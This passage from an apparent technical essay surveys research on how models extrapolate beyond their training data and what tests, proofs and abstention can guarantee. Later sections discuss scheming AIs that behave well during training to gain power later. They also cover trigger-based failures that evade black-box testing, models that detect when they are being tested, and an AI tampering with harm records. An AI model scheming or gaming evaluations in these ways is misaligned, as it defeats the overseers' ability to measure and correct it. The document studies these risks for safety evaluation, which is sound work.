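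Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, prove that such experiments can determine the effects of combinations exactly if the noise acts in a different place. In their model, the outcome is a sum of separate effects and interaction terms of the form *g*(β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + noise), where *g* is a curve. Suppose *g* is the exponential function, both β's are 1, and the doses run from 0 to 1. Full doses of both drugs bring the sum inside *g* to 2 before noise is added. A full dose of one drug also brings it to 2 when the noise is 1. The analyst can therefore learn the part of the curve needed for the combination from the extreme results of single-drug experiments. This requires the whole distribution of outcomes, because averages alone don't show those extremes.

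The theorem gives the distribution of outcomes for every combination of doses within the ranges tested for each drug separately. It requires that the noise be unbounded and that more noise always raise the outcome. Each interaction must involve a different set of features, and the noise must grow at a different rate in each. The curves must be built from exponentials, because with plain polynomials two models with different interactions can fit the single-drug data equally well. The same can happen if the noise enters every interaction as a simple multiple of the same random number.

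The conditions concern the true process, and the neural networks that Šola and colleagues trained don't enforce all of them. Their results on real data were mixed. On one cancer-drug screen, they trained on 11,856 single-drug measurements and predicted 358,560 measurements of drug pairs. Their mean squared error was 1.05 times the variance of the single-drug outcomes, against 1.68 times for a purely additive network. Their typical error was therefore still about one standard deviation. On a second screen, the additive network did better, at 0.73 against 0.82. Their method had the lowest error on seven of eight tasks in predicting how combinations of training settings affect a neural network's accuracy.

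Effects may also add up in hidden variables even if they don't in the measurements. *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption* (von Kügelgen, Ketterer and colleagues, 2025) studies cells in which researchers have switched off certain genes. In its model, each cell has a hidden state, switching off a gene shifts this state by a fixed amount, and an unknown curved function turns the state into measurements. The theorem requires that this function be invertible, that the hidden state follow a bell curve with a known number of dimensions, and that the tested genes shift the state in enough different directions. Data on untreated cells, cells without gene 1 and cells without gene 2 then determine exactly what happens to cells without both.

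The theorem doesn't cover a third gene that nobody has switched off. Even if its shift equals the sum of the first two, nothing in the data would show it. The result also fails if switching off two genes together shifts the hidden state by more or less than the sum of their separate shifts. On real gene data, the method did better than earlier deep-learning approaches but only as well as a linear version of itself. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) makes the same point about unseen cases for a wider class of models. Two models that agree on every observed attribute must agree on an unseen one only if a further assumption ties it to the observed ones.

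### Changes that leave the answer alone

A photograph of a cow on the moon is far outside the support of most training sets, yet people recognize the cow. Kong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Extrapolation*, explain this by assuming that hidden factors of two kinds produce each image. The factors *c* determine the correct label and take familiar values, while the factors *s*, such as the background, take new ones:

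image = *g*(*c*, *s*), label = *h*(*c*)

If a model can recover *c* from the new image, it can use what it learned in training. How far *s* may move depends on how much of the image it affects. A new background changes only some of the pixels, and under the paper's conditions *c* remains recoverable however strange the background is. A new camera angle may change every pixel. Recovering *c* then requires that the classes be clearly distinct and the new angle be close to familiar ones, since a cat seen from behind may look like some other animal.

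No method can work if all the hidden factors change at once, or if the label depends on the factors that change. Training data may not show which factors those are, just as the crates in the warehouse can't show whether a crate's lid or its label is the background.

### Mechanisms that stay the same

If mechanisms are stable and only the mix of familiar inputs can change, reweighting the training data gives the model's error for any particular mix. If the mix could be anything, the error is at most the error rate on the kind of input the model handles worst. A model that misjudges 0.1 percent of all crates but 5 percent of dented ones could misjudge 5 percent in a warehouse that receives only dented crates.

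In more complicated cases, researchers write down which mechanisms they expect to stay the same. A causal diagram has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. A *selection diagram* adds a marker pointing at every variable whose mechanism may differ between two environments. The important assumptions concern the variables without markers, whose mechanisms must be the same in both environments.

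In *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits*, Park and Lee (2025) show why such differences matter with an example in which doctors in Boston use data from Houston to choose a treatment. The paper's figures fit a case where patients with some unobserved trait do well only without the drug, and all other patients do well only with it. (The equation printed for the outcome has an extra term and would give different figures.) If 40 percent of people in Houston have the trait, treating everyone succeeds for 60 percent and treating nobody succeeds for 40 percent. If 70 percent of people in Boston have it, the rates are 30 and 70 percent, so the better policy in Houston is the worse one in Boston. A selection diagram would mark each variable that the trait affects.

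Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, turn a selection diagram into a bound on a model's error. They search over every collection of structural causal models, with one model per environment, for the collection that makes the error as large as possible:

maximize the error in the new environment

subject to: each training environment's causal model reproduces the data from that environment, and any two environments share each mechanism that the diagram leaves unmarked between them

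There are infinitely many causal models, but when the variables have finitely many values, a standard form covers them all. Suppose *X* and *Y* are each 0 or 1, *X* affects *Y*, and hidden causes affect both. However complicated the hidden causes are, in any one case they make *Y* 0 whatever *X* is, 1 whatever *X* is, equal to *X*, or the opposite of *X*. They also set *X* to 0 or 1, so a causal model reduces to the probabilities of eight combinations, and in this example the search becomes a linear program. The paper proves that the maximum is a sharp upper bound. For images and other large inputs, the researchers represent the mechanisms with neural networks and look for the maximum in small steps, by gradient ascent.

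One example has ten binary causes. The correct answer is whether an odd number of them equal 1, except that a hidden factor reverses it in 20 percent of cases. An unstable clue reveals the hidden factor almost perfectly in training, but the clue's mechanism may change. Another variable, a stable effect of the answer, copies the answer 90 percent of the time and the unstable clue otherwise.

| What the classifier uses | Error, first training environment | Error, second training environment | Error, one new environment |
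|---|---|---|---|
| The ten causes and the unstable clue | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| The ten causes | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The stable effect | 3% | 5% | 4% |

A developer who looked only at training errors would choose the first classifier. In the new environment shown here, the unstable clue has become random, so that classifier is barely better than guessing. It would do even worse if the clue became misleading. The researchers searched for compatible environments and found one where its error was 90 percent. The worst error they found for the third classifier was about 5 percent.

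Both figures are too low. The diagram allows an environment in which the clue always indicates the opposite of the hidden factor, and the first classifier is then wrong every time. It also allows one in which the clue always contradicts the correct answer, and the third classifier then has an error of 10 percent. The theorem is about the true maximum, but a gradient search may stop before reaching it and so underestimate the worst case, which is dangerous in a safety claim.

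The same researchers tested image classifiers that decide whether a handwritten digit is five or higher. The digits were red or green, and the color agreed with the label for 90 percent of images in one training environment and 80 percent in the other. In the diagram, only the mechanism for color could change.

| Training method | Estimated worst-case error |
|---|---|
| Minimize the average error | 0.95 |
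| Minimize the error in the worse training environment | 0.90 |
| Look for features related to the label in the same way in both environments | 0.65 |
| Train on gray images, without color | 0.25 |

The first three methods are standard, and all of them did worse than guessing, which has an error of 0.5. In the usual version of this task, a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so no classifier can reliably get an error below 0.25.

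Jalaldoust and colleagues also reached a worst-case error of about 0.25 with color images, by repeatedly finding the worst environment for the current classifier and adding data from it to the training set. The first such environment happened to link green with high digits, so the retrained classifier relied on color, and its worst-case error rose to nearly 1. The next environment reversed the link, which made color useless in the combined data, so the classifier learned to use the shapes. They point out that the comparison with the standard methods is unequal because their method also received the diagram.

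People supplied that diagram, so the guarantee depends on their knowledge being correct. Training data can contradict part of the diagram, for example if a mechanism it treats as the same in two training environments turns out to differ. But no training data can show that a mechanism will stay the same in deployment. If the warehouse's supplier starts packing paint in blue crates with round labels, the mechanism that links packaging to contents has changed, and any bound derived from a diagram that doesn't mark that mechanism as changeable is invalid.

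The method also assumes that every combination of variables has positive probability in training. It therefore bounds the damage from changed mechanisms but doesn't directly cover new combinations, such as a blue lid with a square label.

### Strength and checkability

The breakage rate at 20 kilos shows how several of these assumptions compare. The data still cover only 5 to 15 kilos.

| Assumption about breakage | Rate at 20 kilos | What the data could show to refute it |
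|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 100% | Nothing |
| It never falls as weight rises | 30 to 100% | A fall |
| It changes by at most 3 points per kilo | 15 to 45% | A steeper change |
| Its slope stays in the observed range | 35 to 45% | Nothing |
| It follows a straight line | A single value | Any curve |

The straight line is the strongest assumption because it implies that the slope stays in the observed range. The slope assumption implies the cap of 3 points and, because every observed slope is positive, that breakage never falls. Neither of these implies the other. The curvature assumption doesn't fit into this order because it contradicts the slope assumption.

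The strongest assumption here is the easiest to refute, and these data refute it because the slope varies from 1 to 3. The assumption that slopes stay within their observed range is weaker, but one-sided data can never contradict it because its limits come from those data. Withholding the heaviest crates and predicting their breakage rate from the rest would give some idea of how reliable that assumption is.

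The assumptions that make combinations exactly predictable are about as strong as assuming a straight line. Additivity is the easiest to check, because testing a few mixed combinations is enough to reveal an interaction. The conditions on noise and hidden states are much harder to check, since nobody measures these directly. A selection diagram is a stronger assumption when it leaves more mechanisms unmarked. Adding a marker makes the diagram more credible, but either widens the bound or leaves it unchanged. If every variable has a marker, the diagram allows any error from 0 to 100 percent.

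## Narrowing the bounds by assuming which functions training prefers

An assumption about inductive bias gives each function that fits the training data a probability of being the one training returns. Assumptions about smoothness, shape or mechanisms exclude some of these functions and treat the rest alike. With the probabilities, the developer can calculate an expected harm rate, or set aside functions that training would almost never return.

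### From a worst case to a probability

Take the two functions that reach the ends of the no-assumption bound. On familiar inputs they behave identically, and 0.1 percent of their outputs are harmful. On unfamiliar inputs, which make up 2 percent of deployment, one always refuses and the other always causes harm. Suppose training returned one of these two, and let *p* be the probability that it was the harmful one. Then

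predicted harm rate = 0.098% + *p* × 2%

| Probability of the harmful function | Predicted harm rate | Rates compatible with the data |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.098% | 0.098% or 2.098% |
| 10% | 0.298% | 0.098% or 2.098% |
| 1% | 0.118% | 0.098% or 2.098% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.098% or 2.098% |

The prediction falls by a factor of eleven from the top row to the bottom, although the data are the same in every row. The prediction is also an average that neither function would produce.

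More training data would not change *p*. Bayes' rule multiplies each function's prior probability by the probability it gives to the data. Both functions give the data the same probability, so the ratio between them stays as the developer set it. She doesn't have to choose a single value for *p*. If she can defend only the claim that *p* is between 0.1 and 10 percent, the predicted rate is between 0.1 and 0.298 percent.

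The probability could be a degree of belief or the share of training runs with different seeds that produce the harmful function. Researchers can investigate this share by experiment.

### Random networks and simple functions

Researchers can find out which functions a network produces most often by repeatedly setting its weights at random. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis did this in 2018 and found that simple functions came up far more often than complex ones. But the strength of this bias barely changed with how they drew the weights, so they could not show that it was the reason trained networks do well. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) found a kind of network in which they could vary the strength of the bias.

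Their networks take seven binary inputs and return 0 or 1, so each function can be written as a string of 128 zeros and ones, one for each possible input. There are 2^128 such functions, or about 3 × 10^38. The researchers drew 100 million random sets of weights and measured the complexity *K* of each resulting function by how well its string compresses. The probability of getting a particular function fell roughly as 2^(−*K*). The number of functions with complexity *K* grows roughly as 2^*K*, so a random network is about as likely to compute a function of low complexity as one of high complexity. But a function drawn at random from all 2^128 would almost certainly be complex.

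Drawing the weights from a wider range weakened the bias. The simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but complex functions are so numerous that the networks nearly always computed one.

Mingard and colleagues then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picked one of them at random would do no better than guessing. The strongly biased networks made far fewer errors than the weakly biased ones when the true function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex. Across 1,000 runs the networks learned many different functions, and the function the strongly biased networks learned most often was usually simpler than the true one.

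A bias toward simplicity doesn't determine how the model will treat the warehouse's mixed crates, because the ranking of rules depends on how simplicity is measured. "Follow the lid" and "follow the label" each use one feature, so they are equally simple if we count features. Mingard and others proved in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) that, in very wide random networks, extra layers strengthen a bias toward functions that return nearly the same answer for every input. By that standard, the simplest of the four rules are "require both signs" and "accept either sign", which each give three of the four crates the same answer. Mingard and colleagues report that different measures gave similar results in their experiments, but for a particular pair of rules, the choice of measure may determine which one counts as simpler.

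The bigger limitation is that their test inputs came from the same distribution as the training inputs, both here and in their image experiments. No whole region was missing from the training data, unlike in the case where nobody has seen a blue lid with a square label. They also expect large language models to have further biases that come from the training algorithm.

### Does training resemble a random draw?

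Training adjusts a model's weights in small steps to reduce the error, usually by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a few examples at a time. Mingard and colleagues argue that, to a first approximation, SGD nonetheless returns each function as often as drawing weights at random and keeping those that fit the data would.

Other experiments had given conflicting results on this. Peleg and Hein redrew the weights until a network fitted up to 32 examples, and the resulting networks did worse on new examples than networks trained with SGD. Yang and colleagues used larger datasets and found that typical fitting networks did about as well as trained ones, or better. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the size of the dataset explained the difference. Redrawing weights until a network fitted hundreds of images would take too long,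 so they used a method from physics that estimates how many weight settings have each accuracy by sampling weights while avoiding accuracies it has already visited often. The table gives their results for one small network on images of handwritten digits.

| Training images | Test accuracy of a typical fitting network | Test accuracy after SGD |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% |
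| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% |

The gap shrank from 27 points to 7. It shrank less for a wider network and pictures of clothing, and was still 12 points with 600 images. These networks were unusual because each of their roughly 76,000 to 152,000 weights could take only two values.

Random draws therefore seem to become a better guide to trained networks as the training set grows, at least for accuracy on familiar inputs. Pakman and colleagues did not test the networks on inputs outside the training support.

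### How networks continue beyond their data

In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) directly studied off-support inputs to networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network is made of straight pieces, so its output must eventually become linear along any line leading away from the origin. In their experiments, this happened almost immediately outside the training range, where a straight line explained more than 99 percent of the variation in the output along any such line. They also proved that the slope comes within any small amount ε of a constant at a distance proportional to 1/ε. The proof covers two-layer networks in the limit of infinite width and infinitely small training steps, but the experiments found the same pattern at various depths and widths.

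These bounds apply to the model's predictions, which may be wrong. If the data stop at 15 kilos, where the breakage rate is 30 percent and rising by 3 percentage points per kilo, a ReLU network will probably predict about 45 percent at 20 kilos, whatever the true rate is. Xu and colleagues' networks failed to extrapolate quadratics, cosines and square roots.

They proved that the same idealized networks learn a linear true function everywhere if the training support includes points in every direction from the origin. The training crates don't meet this condition. With lids and labels coded as +1 or −1, they are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so none lies in the direction of a blue lid with a square label. In the experiments, networks also made wrong predictions when one feature had the same value throughout training.

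Networks built from other units extrapolate differently. Those with tanh units, whose output levels off, tend toward a constant, according to *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022). *Exactness at Inference* reports that a GELU network diverged on both sides, even though the GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, grows on one side and flattens on the other.

Earlier training also affects how a model extrapolates. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* tests TimesFM, a forecasting model already trained on other time series, on data from a sine wave and, separately, on data from a polynomial that nearly coincides with that wave between −π and π. The model continued both as a wave. Its error was about 9 percent on the sine wave and almost 100 percent on the polynomial.

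Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that, for images and text, a network's outputs drift toward a constant as inputs become less familiar. The constant is roughly the output that would minimize the training loss if the network had to ignore its input. A classifier, for example, would give each class a probability equal to its share of the training labels. They observed the drift in eight datasets, with three loss functions and with both convolutional networks and transformers. They attribute this to unfamiliar inputs producing weaker signals in the later layers, which leaves the network's built-in constants to determine the output. The finding is compatible with Xu and colleagues' straight-line result, which applies to inputs that grow without limit, because blurring or rotating a photograph does not make its pixel values grow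 that way.

A developer can try to make the constant safe. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each choice in a task with ten classes, where a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4 and abstaining earned 0. The best constant prediction is −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, so a network that falls back on it will abstain. As the images became noisier, the network abstained more often, while an ordinary classifier, which had no reason to learn to abstain, almost never did. If developers could rely on this fallback, they would have grounds for the earlier assumption that at most a tenth of off-support outputs are harmful.

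The drift toward a constant has exceptions that should worry anyone relying on it. Images altered to fool a digit classifier moved its outputs further from the constant. Speckled noise did the same to a model that estimated people's ages from photographs, perhaps because the model processed the speckles as wrinkles. Kang and colleagues admit they can't yet say when the drift will occur.

### Searching for the worst plausible theory

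An average over functions can make a catastrophe look acceptable if the function that causes it has a low probability. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) keep the probabilities but return to a kind of worst case. They consider several theories that are all compatible with the data. If one of them is right, the highest probability of harm under any of them is at least as high as the true probability. To keep far-fetched theories from ruling out every action, they take account of each theory's *posterior*, its probability given the data. Their theories are about the world, but a theory could also be a function that a model may have learned.

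One version of the method picks the theory with the highest product of posterior and predicted harm. If the observations are independent draws from one distribution, and the true theory has a prior probability above zero, the chosen theory's estimate will eventually be at least as high as the true probability of harm. But the proof also requires that no two theories assign the same probabilities to the observations, and functions that differ only outside the training support do. Suppose theory A has a posterior of 95 percent and predicts a 10 percent chance of harm, while theory B has a posterior of 5 percent and predicts certain harm. The products are 0.095 and 0.05, so the method picks A and estimates a 10 percent chance of harm. If the two theories always fit the data equally well, the estimate will stay at 10 percent even if B is true.

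Another version allows for such ties and for observations that aren't independent. It ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one that satisfies

posterior of the theory ≥ α × (total posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it)

If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest estimate among the theories kept.

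Suppose the developer gives the refusing function a prior of 99 percent and the harmful one 1 percent, and wants a 95 percent guarantee, so δ is 0.05. For the guarantee to hold whichever function is true, α must be below 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. The harmful function's 1 percent is above that threshold, so it is not removed, and the bound on harm for an unfamiliar input is 100 percent. Raising α to 0.02 would remove the harmful function, but the guarantee would then hold only if the true function had a prior above 40 percent, so the developer would have to assume that the harmful function is not the true one.

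The researchers tested the method in a simulated game in which an agent chose among ten actions and an unusually high reward caused an explosion. There were 1,024 equally likely theories, so a 95 percent guarantee needs an α below about 0.00005. Over 10,000 episodes, guardrails with an α near zero blocked almost every action, which prevented most explosions but also most rewards. With an α near 1, they blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values did about as well as averaging over the theories.

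Bengio and colleagues also discuss a pair of theories that resembles the honest agent and the evaluation simulator. Under one theory, the data show when harm occurs, and under the other, they show when someone records it. As long as the records are accurate, no data can separate the two. A small enough α keeps both, so if the first theory counts tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper. Nobody yet knows how to compute these posteriors for realistic theories, or how to correct for errors in a neural network that estimates them.

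### What follows from counting functions

Counting is another way to get probabilities. *counting arguments in ai safety* states the general argument that if there are many more Xs than Ys in the space we draw from, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses such an argument about *scheming*, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can gain power later. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, whereas only a narrow range of goals would make a model behave well for its own sake. So there may be far more schemers than non-schemers among the models that perform well in training.

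Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject this reasoning because training does not pick functions at random. They point out that, by the same argument, neural networks shouldn't generalize, since far more of the functions that fit the training data fail on new examples than succeed. Mingard and colleagues' experiment supports their objection, since trained networks did much better than a uniform draw when the true function was simple. Pakman and colleagues' results show that counting weight settings works better than counting functions, but nobody has measured what share of the settings that fit a large model's training data would produce a schemer.

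Carlsmith puts more trust in a looser version of the argument, which does not treat all goals as equally likely. In this version, there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, and we don't know enough about the bias of training to dismiss them. The success of neural networks is weaker evidence against this version. Engineers spent decades finding designs that generalize, and they could use test data to see when they had failed. Other designs, such as Mingard and colleagues' weakly biased networks, do much worse. Developers have no comparable test for a model that behaves well whenever it might be in training.

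Knowing that training prefers simple functions wouldn't necessarily be reassuring. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a simple solution to a hard problem probably relies on a superficial feature that will fail in deployment. If "go to the lamp" is simpler to learn than "go to the parcel", this preference favors the wrong goal.

Manski has a more basic objection to Occam's razor. He finds "simplicity" vague and knows of no serious reason to think that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. He quotes the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg, who defends the razor as a good method of learning without assuming that the truth is simple, but Manski finds its relevance beyond the study of algorithms obscure. His objection is strong against inferring that a model's rule will be correct in a new situation because it is simple. It is weaker against the claim that training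 tends to return simple rules, because that claim is about the training process and could be true even in a complicated world. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), a philosophical discussion of Mingard and colleagues' work, accepts that a prior favoring simplicity has no strict justification. It recommends finding out which restrictive assumptions a learning method makes, since every method must make some.

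On present evidence, Belrose and Pope are right that a bare count of functions is a poor guide, but the measured biases are too crude to supply the *p* that a harm prediction needs. Belrose and Pope should become less confident if models with the same design and equally good training scores often pursued different goals in situations that distinguish those goals, because the bias would then be too weak to select one. Those who share Carlsmith's doubts should become less doubtful if researchers could use a measured bias to predict correctly which of several fitting rules a large model will follow, before anyone tests it outside its training support. To be persuaded, Manski would need a record of cases in which equally well-supported theories were later tested where their predictions differed, and the simpler one proved right more often than chance.

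A developer with a specific worry could estimate *p* directly by retraining. If about 300 independent runs all returned models that refused on the unfamiliar inputs, she could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of runs return the harmful function. Her predicted harm rate would then be below 0.118 percent. That figure would hold only for the same training process and the kinds of unfamiliar input she tried.

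## What tests, proofs and abstention guarantee for a finished model

After training, the developer has one specific function, so she no longer has to predict which of the functions that fit the training data she will get. She can run this function on any input she can construct, inside or outside the training support, without assuming anything about smoothness, mechanisms or inductive bias.

### What clean tests establish

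Suppose the developer draws *n* inputs at random from some distribution and the model handles all of them safely. If its failure rate on that distribution is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)^*n*. She can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any *p* that makes this chance smaller than 5 percent. The borderline case is

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, and ln 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean tests the failure rate is at most about 1 percent, and after 3,000 it is at most about 0.1 percent. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" for medical researchers in 1983.

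The rule is most useful for inputs that training missed. In the earlier example, with 2 percent of deployment inputs off-support, no amount of testing on familiar inputs could guarantee an overall harm rate below 0.5 percent. If the developer can sample the unfamiliar inputs, 14 tests without harm are enough to show with 95 percent confidence that the model causes harm on less than 20 percent of them. Those inputs then add at most 0.4 percentage points to the 0.098 from familiar inputs, which keeps the total below 0.5 percent.

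Those 14 inputs must be a random sample of the unfamiliar inputs that the model will meet, because a clean run gives no bound for any other distribution. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows this with a model whose failures all lie in one region. If test inputs almost never fall in that region and deployment inputs almost always do, the tests will probably find no failures and the deployed model will nearly always fail.

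Inputs that testers invent may differ a lot from the ones users send. Kaur compared two public benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On one measure of similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 with each other and 0.057 with the real queries. The benchmarks therefore don't represent ordinary use. They may still resemble real attacks, as their designers intended, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

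### How far a clean run should shift belief

Kaur also asks how much a clean run should change someone's mind. The calculation compares two hypotheses, that the failure rate is some worrying value *p* and that it is half of that. A clean run multiplies the odds of the worrying hypothesis by

[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]^*n*

If *p* is 1 percent, each clean test multiplies the odds by about 0.995, so it takes 138 tests to halve them.

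| Goal | Tests needed if *p* is 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the worrying rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Give a model with the worrying rate less than a 5% chance of a clean run | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Divide the odds by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Divide the odds by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

Halving the odds is a modest achievement, since someone who started at even odds would still give the worrying rate a 33 percent probability. The number of tests needed is high partly because a failure rate is hard to distinguish from half that rate. If the alternative were a model that never fails, 69 clean tests would halve the odds of a 1 in 100 failure rate.

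The eight public test suites that Kaur examined have at most 2,100 prompts each. Most are large enough to test for failures as common as 1 in 100, but all are far too small to test for failures as rare as 1 in 10,000. For a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, halving the odds takes 138,629 tests without a failure.

A single failure can be evidence in a model's favor. A model with a 1 percent failure rate should fail about five times in 520 tests, so one failure suggests a lower rate. For rarer harms, one failure is stronger evidence against the model than a clean run is for it. A failure that testers can reproduce also proves that the model can fail that way, while no number of clean tests can prove that it can't.

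These figures assume that the tests detect failures. Kaur's *p* is the rate of failures that a fixed scoring method recognizes on the testers' questions. If the method recognizes only half of the harmful outputs, 3,000 clean tests limit the true harm rate to 0.2 percent instead of 0.1 percent. Testers can measure how often their tests detect a fault by running them on a *positive control*, a model known to have the fault. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them.

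Better detection can replace thousands of extra tests. Suppose a red team, whose job is to provoke harmful behavior, succeeds in 90 percent of its campaigns against dangerous models and 10 percent of its campaigns against acceptable ones. One unsuccessful campaign then divides the odds that a model is dangerous by nine, which would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. But if the team succeeded in 85 percent of campaigns against acceptable models instead of 10 percent, an unsuccessful campaign would reduce the odds by only a third. A campaign counts as one trial even if it includes a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on the replies to earlier ones.

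The trials must also be independent. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that passes one of them will probably pass the others. If each template has 25 prompts and the results within a template have a correlation of 0.1, a standard correction divides the sample size by 3.4, so a benchmark of 520 prompts carries about as much information as 153 independent ones.

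### Failures that testing rarely triggers

Two papers from February 2026 state limits on testing as theorems. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers a model that behaves exactly like a safe one unless its input contains some trigger. The trigger has a probability of at most ε in testing and at least δ in deployment, and it changes the average harm by *L*. Theorem 4.1 concerns a tester who draws *m* random test inputs and then estimates the harm rate in deployment. Whatever method she uses, for either the safe model or the unsafe one her average error is at least

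(δ × *L* / 4) × (1 − ε)^*m*

Suppose the trigger occurs in 1 in 10,000 test inputs and in half of deployment inputs. Suppose also that it always causes harm in the unsafe model, while the safe model never causes harm. This minimum error is then 11 percentage points after 1,000 tests and 0.6 points after 30,000. If the trigger never occurs in testing, the minimum stays at 12.5 points however many tests she runs.

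The rule of three implies that 1,000 tests would probably miss such a trigger. The theorem also shows that no statistical method can turn the clean results into a reliable estimate. Under Srivastava's Theorem 6.1, finding a trigger takes 1/ε random tests on average, and a 95 percent chance of finding one takes about 3/ε.

Theorem 5.1 shows that in the worst case, *m* questions find a trigger with a probability of at most *m* × ε, however the tester uses earlier answers to choose them. But the minimum error is then only (ε × *L* / 4) × (1 − *m* × ε), or about 0.002 percentage points with the same numbers, because the theorem's triggers are, on average, as rare in deployment as in testing. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a skilled tester would miss a failure that is common in deployment.

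Srivastava notes that these are worst cases and do not imply that ordinary training produces such models. To get around the limits, Srivastava proposes a probe that reads the model's internal state, but the probe needs random samples from deployment. A developer with enough of these samples could also run the model on them and count the failures.

Theorem 1 of *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) concerns two candidate models that behave identically in the interactions testers observe but differently elsewhere. If testers observe only a finite set of interactions and models can respond to signs that a test is under way, no test of behavior in that set can distinguish the two models.

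This follows almost immediately from the assumption that the models behave identically in testing. It is the earlier argument about fitting functions, applied to conversations. The paper usefully adds that the test itself can be part of the input. A developer who copies users' requests perfectly may still get misleading results if something else about the test, such as its format, lets the model distinguish it from real use.

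Santos-Grueiro also proves that a model's behavior can differ between testing and deployment only to the extent that it receives information about which one it is in. In a simple version of this result, if the best possible detector can sort an even mixture of test and deployment inputs with 55 percent accuracy, the model's harm rates in the two settings differ by at most 2 × 0.55 − 1 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points. That bound is too loose to be much use when the harm is rare. To guarantee a difference of at most 0.1 percentage points, the developer would need to know that no detector could exceed 50.05 percent accuracy.

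### Proofs that cover a whole region

Formal verification can prove that a network's output has some property for every input in a region, even if the region contains infinitely many inputs. Take a tiny network with one input *x* and two ReLU units:

*a* = ReLU(*x*), *b* = ReLU(*x* − 2), harm score = *a* − *b*

Suppose the training inputs lay between 0 and 1, and the developer wants to prove that the harm score stays below 2.5 for every *x* from 1 to 3. The method that needs the least computation passes ranges through the network. Over this region, *a* lies between 1 and 3. Since *x* − 2 lies between −1 and 1, *b* lies between 0 and 1. The score is therefore at least 1 − 1 = 0 and at most 3 − 0 = 3. These limits are correct but too loose to prove that the score stays below 2.5, because the calculation allows *a* to be 3 while *b* is 0, when in fact *b* is 1 whenever *a* is 3.

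A *complete* method, which always finds either a proof or a counterexample, can split the region according to which units are active. If *x* is at most 2, then *b* is 0 and the score is *x*, which is at most 2. If *x* is above 2, both units are active and the score is *x* − (*x* − 2) = 2. So the score is at most 2 throughout the region, even though the training data stopped at the region's edge.

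A network with 100 ReLU units can have up to 2^100, or about 10^30, combinations of active and inactive units. Practical methods avoid checking most of them, but *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) still describes complete verification of ReLU networks as scaling poorly. Passing ranges of values through the network takes much less computation, but the bounds tend to loosen with each layer until they are too wide to be useful.

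*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* also covers changes in the whole distribution, assuming that the change is no larger than a stated amount. Suppose a model's harm score changes by at most 0.5 per unit of distance, and moving inputs an average of 0.02 units would turn the training distribution into the deployment distribution. The average harm score can then rise by at most 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01. Somebody has to justify the 0.02, either by controlling which inputs reach the model or by estimating it from deployment samples.

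A verifier needs both the region and the property stated as mathematical conditions, such as "every image within a small distance of this one" and "the score is below 2.5". Nobody knows how to write such conditions for all the requests that a language model will receive next year, or for all the replies that would do harm. A developer could define a harmful reply as one that a second model scores above some threshold, but the proof would then be only as reliable as the second model's scores.

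The proof also concerns only the model, so it remains valid even if a change in the world makes the proven behavior wrong.

### Acting only where all fitting functions agree

When neither tests nor proofs cover an input, a system can decline to act on it. The most cautious rule is to act only where all functions that fit the training data give the same output.

This works well if the family of functions is simple. Suppose a crate breaks if and only if it weighs more than some unknown threshold. In the data, the heaviest crate that survived weighed 12 kilos and the lightest that broke weighed 14. Every threshold between those weights fits, so the system abstains between 12 and 14 kilos and answers everywhere else. If the assumption is true, it never makes a mistake. It can answer for a crate of 20 kilos when no training crate weighed more than 15. More data narrows the gap, which averages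 about 20 grams with 1,000 crates spread randomly over a range of 10 kilos.

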